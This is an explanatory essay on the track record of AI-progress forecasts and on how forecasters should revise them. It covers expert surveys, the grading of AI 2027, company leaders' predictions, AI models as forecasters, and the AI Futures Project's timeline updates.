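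The respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This may explain why their median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was higher than most LEAP panelists' forecasts for 2026, made several months later. But within the survey, people who expected such machines after 2030 predicted the next year about as well as the rest.

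### Famous open problems in mathematics

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers took part in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. According to Todd, their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help by 2040.

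In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the first of these, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In late October, Todd wrote that nobody had formally validated the solution and that doing so could take several years. A month later, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Their proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

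A Lean check is strong evidence, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the proof relies on no unproved assumptions. Zvi's report is second-hand. The prize rules require publication and two years of acceptance by mathematicians, so neither proof could officially win before late 2028. Whether the second proof would count as AI solving the problem also depends on how much Alpoge contributed.

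If either proof holds up, the event came almost three decades before the researchers' median of 2054. If they had expected the same chance every year, that median would imply about a 4% chance of it happening by September 2026. A single 4% event is weak evidence against a forecast, but AI reportedly solved hundreds of other open problems by October, which makes it less likely that the researchers were just unlucky.

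The survey's median date also depends on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher in the earlier surveys gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fitted a curve to each set and then combined the curves. Suppose someone answers 10% by 2034, 20% by 2044 and 40% by 2074. That person gave no year for 50%, so that year comes from the shape of the fitted curve. Other ways of processing the answers could move the median, but they would hardly bring it near 2026.

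### Grading *AI 2027*

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project checked the predictions for 2025 in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the group had raised this estimate to between 70 and 90%.

The pace compares how long a given change took in the scenario with how long it took in reality:

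pace = time in the scenario / time in reality

If the scenario predicts that some value will be reached after six months and the world reaches it after nine, the pace is 67%. Calculating a pace for each of 15 predictions, grouping them by topic and averaging the groups gave between 58 and 66%, depending on the kind of average. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The direct averages are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. For example, if those seven had a pace of 100% and the other eight a pace of 50%, the direct mean would be 73%. If computing power were one of four topics, the mean of the topics would be 63%.

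Individual scores were just as sensitive to the choice of comparison. METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation from the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. The low score for AI's effect on research speed came mainly from a lower estimate of that effect in early 2025, not from a revised view of its rate of growth, according to a reply on Second Thoughts that appears to be by one of the graders.

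The paper converts this pace into a date by stretching the scenario's calendar. The scenario was published in April 2025, and its takeoff runs through 2027, 21 to 33 months later. Dividing those figures by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that the pace stays the same and that early benchmarks and later research automation fall behind by the same proportion.

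The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, such as AI agents that impress in demonstrations but remain unreliable. They admitted that some were already true when they wrote them. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found a lead of zero to two months. Nobody can calculate a pace for most of the descriptive predictions, and the authors have an interest in giving themselves a good grade.

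Kokotajlo is known as a forecaster partly for a scenario he wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander credits him with getting almost all of it right, though Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and so isn't a neutral judge. Kokotajlo placed American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected more AI propaganda than appeared.

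### Company leaders' dates

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) concluded that the 90% prediction had not come true, even if it applied only to his own company, Anthropic. Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%, an estimate made before METR's findings at the company.

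AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions by prominent people and counts one, the Olympiad gold medal, as a success. The four failures include Amodei's claim about code and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so one in five isn't a typical success rate.

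Todd, by contrast, thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was an exception to the general pessimism about AI in mathematics. In July 2025 he predicted the sort of breakthrough that was claimed a year later. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

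Todd and the ledger can both be right, because a prediction that comes true a year late fails a strict test but is still more accurate than one that is off by ten years. Loosely worded predictions can also be judged differently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the ledger marks this as false. The AI Futures Project made a very similar prediction, that coding agents would work more like employees that year, and judged it fairly accurate.

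### AI models as forecasters

On ordinary questions, AI models now forecast about as well as the best people. An AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate Metaculus contest that summer, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points a year earlier. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, notes that a gap as small as 0.26 points could easily be chance.

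Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the questions resolved so far on another leaderboard are mostly about the near future and topics with plenty of data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which policymakers often need answered.

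Long forecasts of fast growth expose a more specific weakness. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested language models on simulated worlds from FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which players build empires. The researchers paused a game between computer players partway through and wrote a report on the state of the world. A language model read the report and predicted later values, such as an empire's money or territory, by giving five points of a probability distribution, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. The researchers then resumed the game and scored the whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score.

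Reversals are common in these worlds. In 91% of them an empire's treasury lost more than 40% of its peak value, and territory, population and number of cities each declined in 35 to 48%. The rank correlation between language models' ECI scores and their accuracy is 1 if the more capable model always forecasts better and −1 if it always forecasts worse. Across 28 models, it was 0.67 for the nearest date and −0.42 for the furthest (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02).

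The more capable models detected growth more readily and extended it further. They raised their 90th percentile but left their 10th almost unchanged, so their 90th percentile was far too high when growth collapsed. More capable models still gave better forecasts of technology counts, which can't fall in the game.

To find the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure reversed them. Again, more capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62. When growth was linear before the crash, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.61, so a crash alone was not enough to cause the problem. The problem also appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles, but not influenza. Telling the models what the numbers represented fixed it for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. In one Brazilian example,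 Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

When asked only whether a value would pass a single threshold, the same models did better as they became more capable. Contests made up of yes-or-no questions can therefore miss this weakness. But the study used the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation cases because the trend had broken, so they can't show how often models fail this way in practice. The study also predates the strongest models of late 2026 and did not test forecasts of AI progress.

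AI progress has the same fast growth, but its recent breaks in trend have mostly been upward. A model that extends every exponential would have forecast AI well since 2024, but it could do very badly if progress stalled.

### Why the record can't rank forecasters

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were close to right. His own five formal forecasts fit the general pattern of underestimation, since three had results within his stated ranges and the other two were much too slow. But superforecasters were slightly closer than experts on the 80% time horizon and gave an earlier date for eight-hour tasks, so one more question could change the ranking.

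There are also fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. A better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together, so one surprise counts several times. If n forecasts have errors with the same correlation r between each pair, they contain about as much information about a forecaster's average error as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

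Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure) provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent questions. A forecaster who misses all ten in the same direction may therefore have made only one or two separate mistakes.

Almost all the recent questions also cover a period when progress sped up. Someone who always predicts fast progress would have beaten a careful forecaster in those years. Simon's 1965 forecast would likewise have lost to a habit of always predicting slow progress. Forecasters also need results from a slow period to tell skill from a habit of predicting fast or slow progress.

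Scoring forecasts early adds a bias toward finding underestimates. Because record scores don't fall, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low by October, but it could not yet have proved too high. LEAP's forecasts for 2030 will have the same problem for years.

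## How should forecasts change as evidence arrives, and how have they changed?

LEAP's questions about 2030 will have no answers for years, but the people who rely on forecasts have to make decisions before then. Forecasters therefore have to revise on partial evidence, and probability theory gives a rule for how much to revise.

### Weighing an old model against a rival

Suppose a forecaster mostly believes that progress will continue at its old pace, but gives a 10% weight to a rival model in which the pace has doubled. A study then finds fast progress. The old model gave that finding a 4% chance, and the rival gave it 40%. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the chance it gave to what happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

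P(rival, given the finding) = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.04) = 0.040 / 0.076 ≈ 53%

The finding was ten times as likely under the rival model as under the old one, so the odds on the rival rise from 1:9 to 10:9. If the old model predicts a gain of 15 index points a year and the rival predicts 30, the weighted average forecast rises from 16.5 points to about 23.

The result counts against the old model because a believable rival made it more likely. The old model's 4% probability for the result would not be enough on its own to discredit it, since someone who makes 20 independent predictions has a 56% chance of seeing at least one outcome that unlikely, even if their model is perfect. The rival's final probability also depends on its starting probability. A rival that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence, and one that starts at 1% rises to only 9% after this result.

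Doubt about the measurement usually weakens the shift. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the study is flawed, and a flawed study has a 40% chance of finding fast progress whatever the truth. The chance of the finding under the old model is then

0.70 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 14.8%

The chance of the finding under the rival is still 40%, but that is now only 2.7 times its chance otherwise, so the rival's probability ends at 23% instead of 53%. The type of flaw matters as much as its probability. If a flawed study could never find fast progress, any study that found it would have to be sound, and the rival would still end at 53%.

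### Why revisions should be unpredictable

Before the study comes out, the forecaster can work out what each result would do. The chance that it finds fast progress is 7.6%, which would raise the rival's weight to 53%. Otherwise the weight falls slightly, to 6.5%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

0.076 × 0.526 + 0.924 × 0.065 ≈ 0.10

This is the same probability the forecaster started with. Statisticians call a series with this property a martingale. Anyone who expects to hold a higher probability next month already has a reason to raise it today. Upward and downward moves don't have to be equally common, though. Here the forecaster has a 92% chance of a small move down and an 8% chance of a large move up.

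The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as "an Automated Coder exists by the end of 2028", but not to median dates, which can drift predictably. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, the median wait is always 6.6 years, so the median date moves a year later for every year the event doesn't happen. A forecaster whose median date keeps moving later has not necessarily made a mistake.

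### Testing a record of revisions

It is possible to check whether a forecaster revises sensibly without knowing anything about AI. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares how much a probability moves with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average, because forecasts should change only when the forecaster learns something.

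Take a forecast that goes from 50% to 20%, then 60%, then 90%:

movement = 0.30² + 0.40² + 0.30² = 0.34

fall in uncertainty = 0.50 × 0.50 − 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.16

The forecast's movement was about twice its fall in uncertainty, but a single path like this proves nothing, because the two are equal only on average. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone watching two coin tosses and estimating the chance of two heads. The estimate starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then ends at 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. The average is 3/16, the same as the starting uncertainty, although no single path has that value.

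For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound rejects rational updating with 95% confidence only if the movement exceeds 5. A tighter bound lowers the limit to 2.69, which is still far above 0.34. A single forecast that moves too little can never fail the test, because the forecaster may have seen little news. A practical test pools many forecasts, and Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3.

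Researchers tested whether forecasts move by the right amount as evidence arrives, using data from more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, and people who changed their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports betting market moved by almost exactly the right amount once the researchers had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

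Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a test that also works for forecasts of quantities, such as inflation or oil prices. It asks whether one revision predicts the next:

r_t = a + b · r_{t−1} + e_t

Here r_t is the latest revision, r_{t−1} is the one before and e_t is the unpredictable part. If forecasters use all the available information, b is zero. A positive b means they spread their response to news over several revisions. Nordhaus found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests on economic and energy forecasts. A panel's average can show this pattern even if every member is rational, because some members learn the news later than others.

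Forecasts on a single AI question are rarely revised often enough to test whether they are rational. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) dealt with a similar shortage by pooling revisions across several events. Pooling helps less with AI because one new model can change every forecast at once.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full record of how its forecasts have changed. The table gives its two main forecasters' median dates, grouped by milestone because dates for different milestones can't be compared. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it is a higher bar than an Automated Coder (AC) or a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

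| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| AC | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| AC | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| SAR | August 2026 | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| SAR | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| TED-AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
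| TED-AI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the two versions of the project's model forecast the superhuman coder, a forerunner of the AC, for 2027 and 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030.

Both men then moved their forecasts later, for reasons listed in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Lifland moved his TED-AI date to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from the replacement model. That month, Kokotajlo said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario.

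The new model came out in December, and much of the press coverage exaggerated the change. 一色, editor of the Japanese publication Deep Insider, reported that the forecast had slipped by about four years, to May 2031 for an AC and July 2034 for superintelligence. 一色 attributed the delay to power shortages, data centre delays and limited chip supply, but the forecasters gave other reasons for their revisions. The four-year figure seems to come from comparing the scenario's 2027, which was the most likely year, with the new model's output. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Some newspapers also attributed the website's default forecast to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's settings.

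In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) moved their AC and TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. They had switched to METR's enlarged task set and added results for three new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

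In a simple calculation, Kokotajlo's faster trend brings the date forward by 18 months and his lower requirement for an AC by another six. The calculation starts from the record 80% horizon at the time, about 1.5 hours, counts a working year as 2,000 hours and keeps the doubling time constant. Reaching a three-year horizon then takes about 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one, while reaching a one-year horizon at the new rate takes 42. The total shift was smaller in the full model because the doubling time shrinks. Part of the revision still came from a judgment about what an AC requires, which METR's data could not settle.

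Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave softer reasons. Coding agents had become much more popular, and some researchers inside AI companies still expected automated AI research sooner than Kokotajlo's team did. The team gave these claims only a little weight because many others expected it later.

By August, with the coding uplift and revenue anchors added, the AC dates had moved another six or seven months earlier, which Lifland and colleagues described as a small change. The forecast ranges were still very wide. Kokotajlo's 80% range for an AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

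### The November revision

The project's November update moved the SAR dates further than its August update had moved the AC dates. Zvi quotes Lifland saying that his SAR median moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, if nobody deliberately slowed AI down by much. They named METR's study of Anthropic as the biggest single reason for the update. From that study they inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

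The opening example used the same 4%, but the real case has no agreed rival model or starting weight. Lifland and colleagues filtered the simulated futures, which applies Bayes' rule only among futures the model can produce. But a surprise this large makes explanations outside the model more likely.

The 1.7 itself combines two uncertain estimates. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capability index had gone from gaining about 15 points a year to about 29, and that METR introduced AI's 80% share of the acceleration with the words "We guess". Suppose the causes add up, so that AI's share applies to the extra pace:

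| Total speed-up | AI's share | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 80% | 1.24 times |
| 2 times | 50% | 1.5 times |
| 2 times | 80% | 1.8 times |
| 3 times | 80% | 2.6 times |

If the true value is near the low end of METR's range, the August model fits the result fairly well, but if it is near the high end, the model was even further off than its developers thought.

New evidence came within days, when OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. The paper examined how coding agents were speeding up the company's own research. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. Progress on OpenAI's version of the ECI was only 17% faster than Epoch AI's longer-run estimate, although the comparison is rough because the two indexes differ.

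A forecaster who gives the rival model a 53% probability should move back down after a result like that. Suppose the result was twice as likely under the old model as under the rival. The odds for the rival then fall from 10:9 to 5:9, and its probability drops to 36%. The drop should be smaller if the rival model is about Anthropic alone, because OpenAI's pace is then weaker evidence about it.

OpenAI's staff also provided evidence on AI's research taste, which the filtered AI Futures Model typically put at a median researcher's level by September 2026. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's specialists said people had come up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Researchers still thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions, though one pretraining researcher was not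 at all sure this would last. They were judging their own skill, but their opinions are some evidence against an SAR in early 2027.

### LEAP and Metaculus

Larger groups have given later dates, partly because they were forecasting different things. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives these results, and Metaculus's list of AGI questions from late July gives its forecasters' dates:

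| Group | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |

LEAP's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than unconditional dates would be. The panel's median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%. If half of that falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and an unconditional median would be later than 2050. Metaculus's weakly general AI has to pass a fixed list of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Its general system also has to assemble a model car, so progress in robotics could move Metaculus's date for the general system without affecting LEAP's dates.

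The two sources can therefore move in opposite directions after the same news. A new model that is excellent at office work might make LEAP's date earlier, while Metaculus's weakly general date moves later because nobody has run the required tests. LEAP's median might also change because different people answered. The figures in the table all predate METR's November report, so they can't show whether these groups found it as convincing as the AI Futures Project did.

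### Do forecasters just follow the news?

In January 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for TED-AI was 2027. A year later it was the end of 2030, but by November 2026 he thought an intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027. To a critic, he seems to move his forecasts later when models disappoint and earlier when they impress. The reply is that strong evidence justifies large changes, and that refusing to change would have been worse.

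Zvi makes nearly the opposite criticism. He thinks many forecasters moved in the right direction but months too late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying that their research was speeding up. He notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, which came out about six weeks before METR published, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He also worries that some people then went too far and began to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

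Both criticisms could apply to the same person. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. People who forecast AI constantly see weak evidence, such as one more benchmark score, and rarely get anything as informative as spending 11 weeks inside a company.

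The AI Futures Project's past forecasts suggest somewhat more that its forecasters react too slowly to evidence than that they overreact. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and then moved later. Kokotajlo's moved earlier four times, then later four times. Counting the April 2026 update and excluding one half-year change that is probably rounding, 11 of 15 revisions went in the same direction as the one before, which is the pattern Nordhaus found. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, 11 or more would do so about 6% of the time, but the two men's revisions aren't independent because they share evidence and a model, and some of the early medians are reconstructions. A median can also move later without any forecasting error as time passes and AGI doesn't arrive, although one year without AGI can't easily explain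 a shift of more than three years.

Part of the November jump also comes from the publishing schedule. The project compared METR's finding with a forecast from August, so the update combined nearly three months of news. Someone who had revised their forecast in September, after the Opus 5.5 report, would have been less surprised in November. METR's finding was still partly new, because the Opus figure estimated the total speed-up, while METR also estimated how much of it came from AI.

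Moving a forecast by one to three years is reasonable after a result that the old forecast gave less than a 4% chance. The authors' agreement deserves less weight, because they all relied on the same report, and Anthropic had redacted much of its evidence. Zvi's figure for an SAR in 2027, somewhat under 50%, leaves more room for a mistake in that report.

People who forecast the same date can also have good reasons to react differently to new evidence. Epoch AI points out that one person may forecast a late date because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, and another because they think benchmarks reveal little about real work. A run of high scores should change the first person's forecast a lot and the second's hardly at all. Naam, who is closer to the second, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google should make forecasters expect slower progress, because AI does much worse on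 messy real tasks and the gap is growing.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from Redwood Research, describes a smaller gap. Its estimated time horizons are two or three times shorter on AI companies' internal tasks than on METR's, with no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. If Naam is right that the gap is growing, a forecaster should discount each new METR record more than the last, whereas a constant gap would delay a forecast by only one or two doublings.

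### Practices that make revisions easier to judge

A forecaster who gives a date and a probability has to revise the forecast even when nothing happens. Suppose someone gives an SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, spread evenly over the year. If none has arrived by the end of June, half of that 60% is gone, and the chance for the rest of the year is 0.30/0.70, or 43%. A forecaster who still says 60% in July has in effect become more optimistic and should explain why. Augenblick and Rabin's test also works on probabilities for fixed dates, but not on a series of medians, because a three-year shift in the median may be large or small depending on how uncertain the forecaster was.

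Forecasters can also name in advance the results that would change their minds. When Redwood Research argued against Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, it said that by then AI might instead roughly double the speed of research engineering inside the leading companies and usually succeed at tasks that take a skilled engineer there a full day. The November estimates suggest that AI reached the doubling early, since a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress implies about a 2.6-fold gain in research labour. This gave anyone who had relied on Redwood Research's low odds for Anthropic's prediction a clear reason to raise them, without arguing about what the original post meant. Redwood Research also asked how likely Anthropic thought its own prediction was, because the company's wording sometimes suggested more than 50% and sometimes less.

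It is useful for forecasters to write down why they changed a forecast, because people forget their reasons. Lifland's median moved from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, one of the largest changes in his record, and he later couldn't remember exactly why. He thinks a further move to 2035 came at least partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Other people's opinions are evidence, but if those people have read the same reports as the forecaster, treating their opinions as separate evidence counts the reports twice.

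The most useful reasons for changing a forecast identify a specific error, so that readers can check whether their own forecasts depend on the same assumption. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises an earlier expectation that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It found that the horizon was about 20 times as long. Todd likewise traced some of his early errors to reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale. After a score rose from 2% to 4%, he would expect a score of 10% to rise to about 12% at the same pace, when he should have expected it to double to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected this.

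Forecasters should keep old forecasts available next to new ones, with the definitions and conditions that applied at the time. The AI Futures Project keeps dated versions on its website, so readers can compare Kokotajlo's April forecast with his January one. It admits that it did not display its old medians prominently, which made it easier for the press to make the misleading comparisons. When a group changes its model as well as its data, it can run the old model on the new data. For the April update, that would have separated the effect of METR's new results from the effect of Kokotajlo's lower requirement for an AC.
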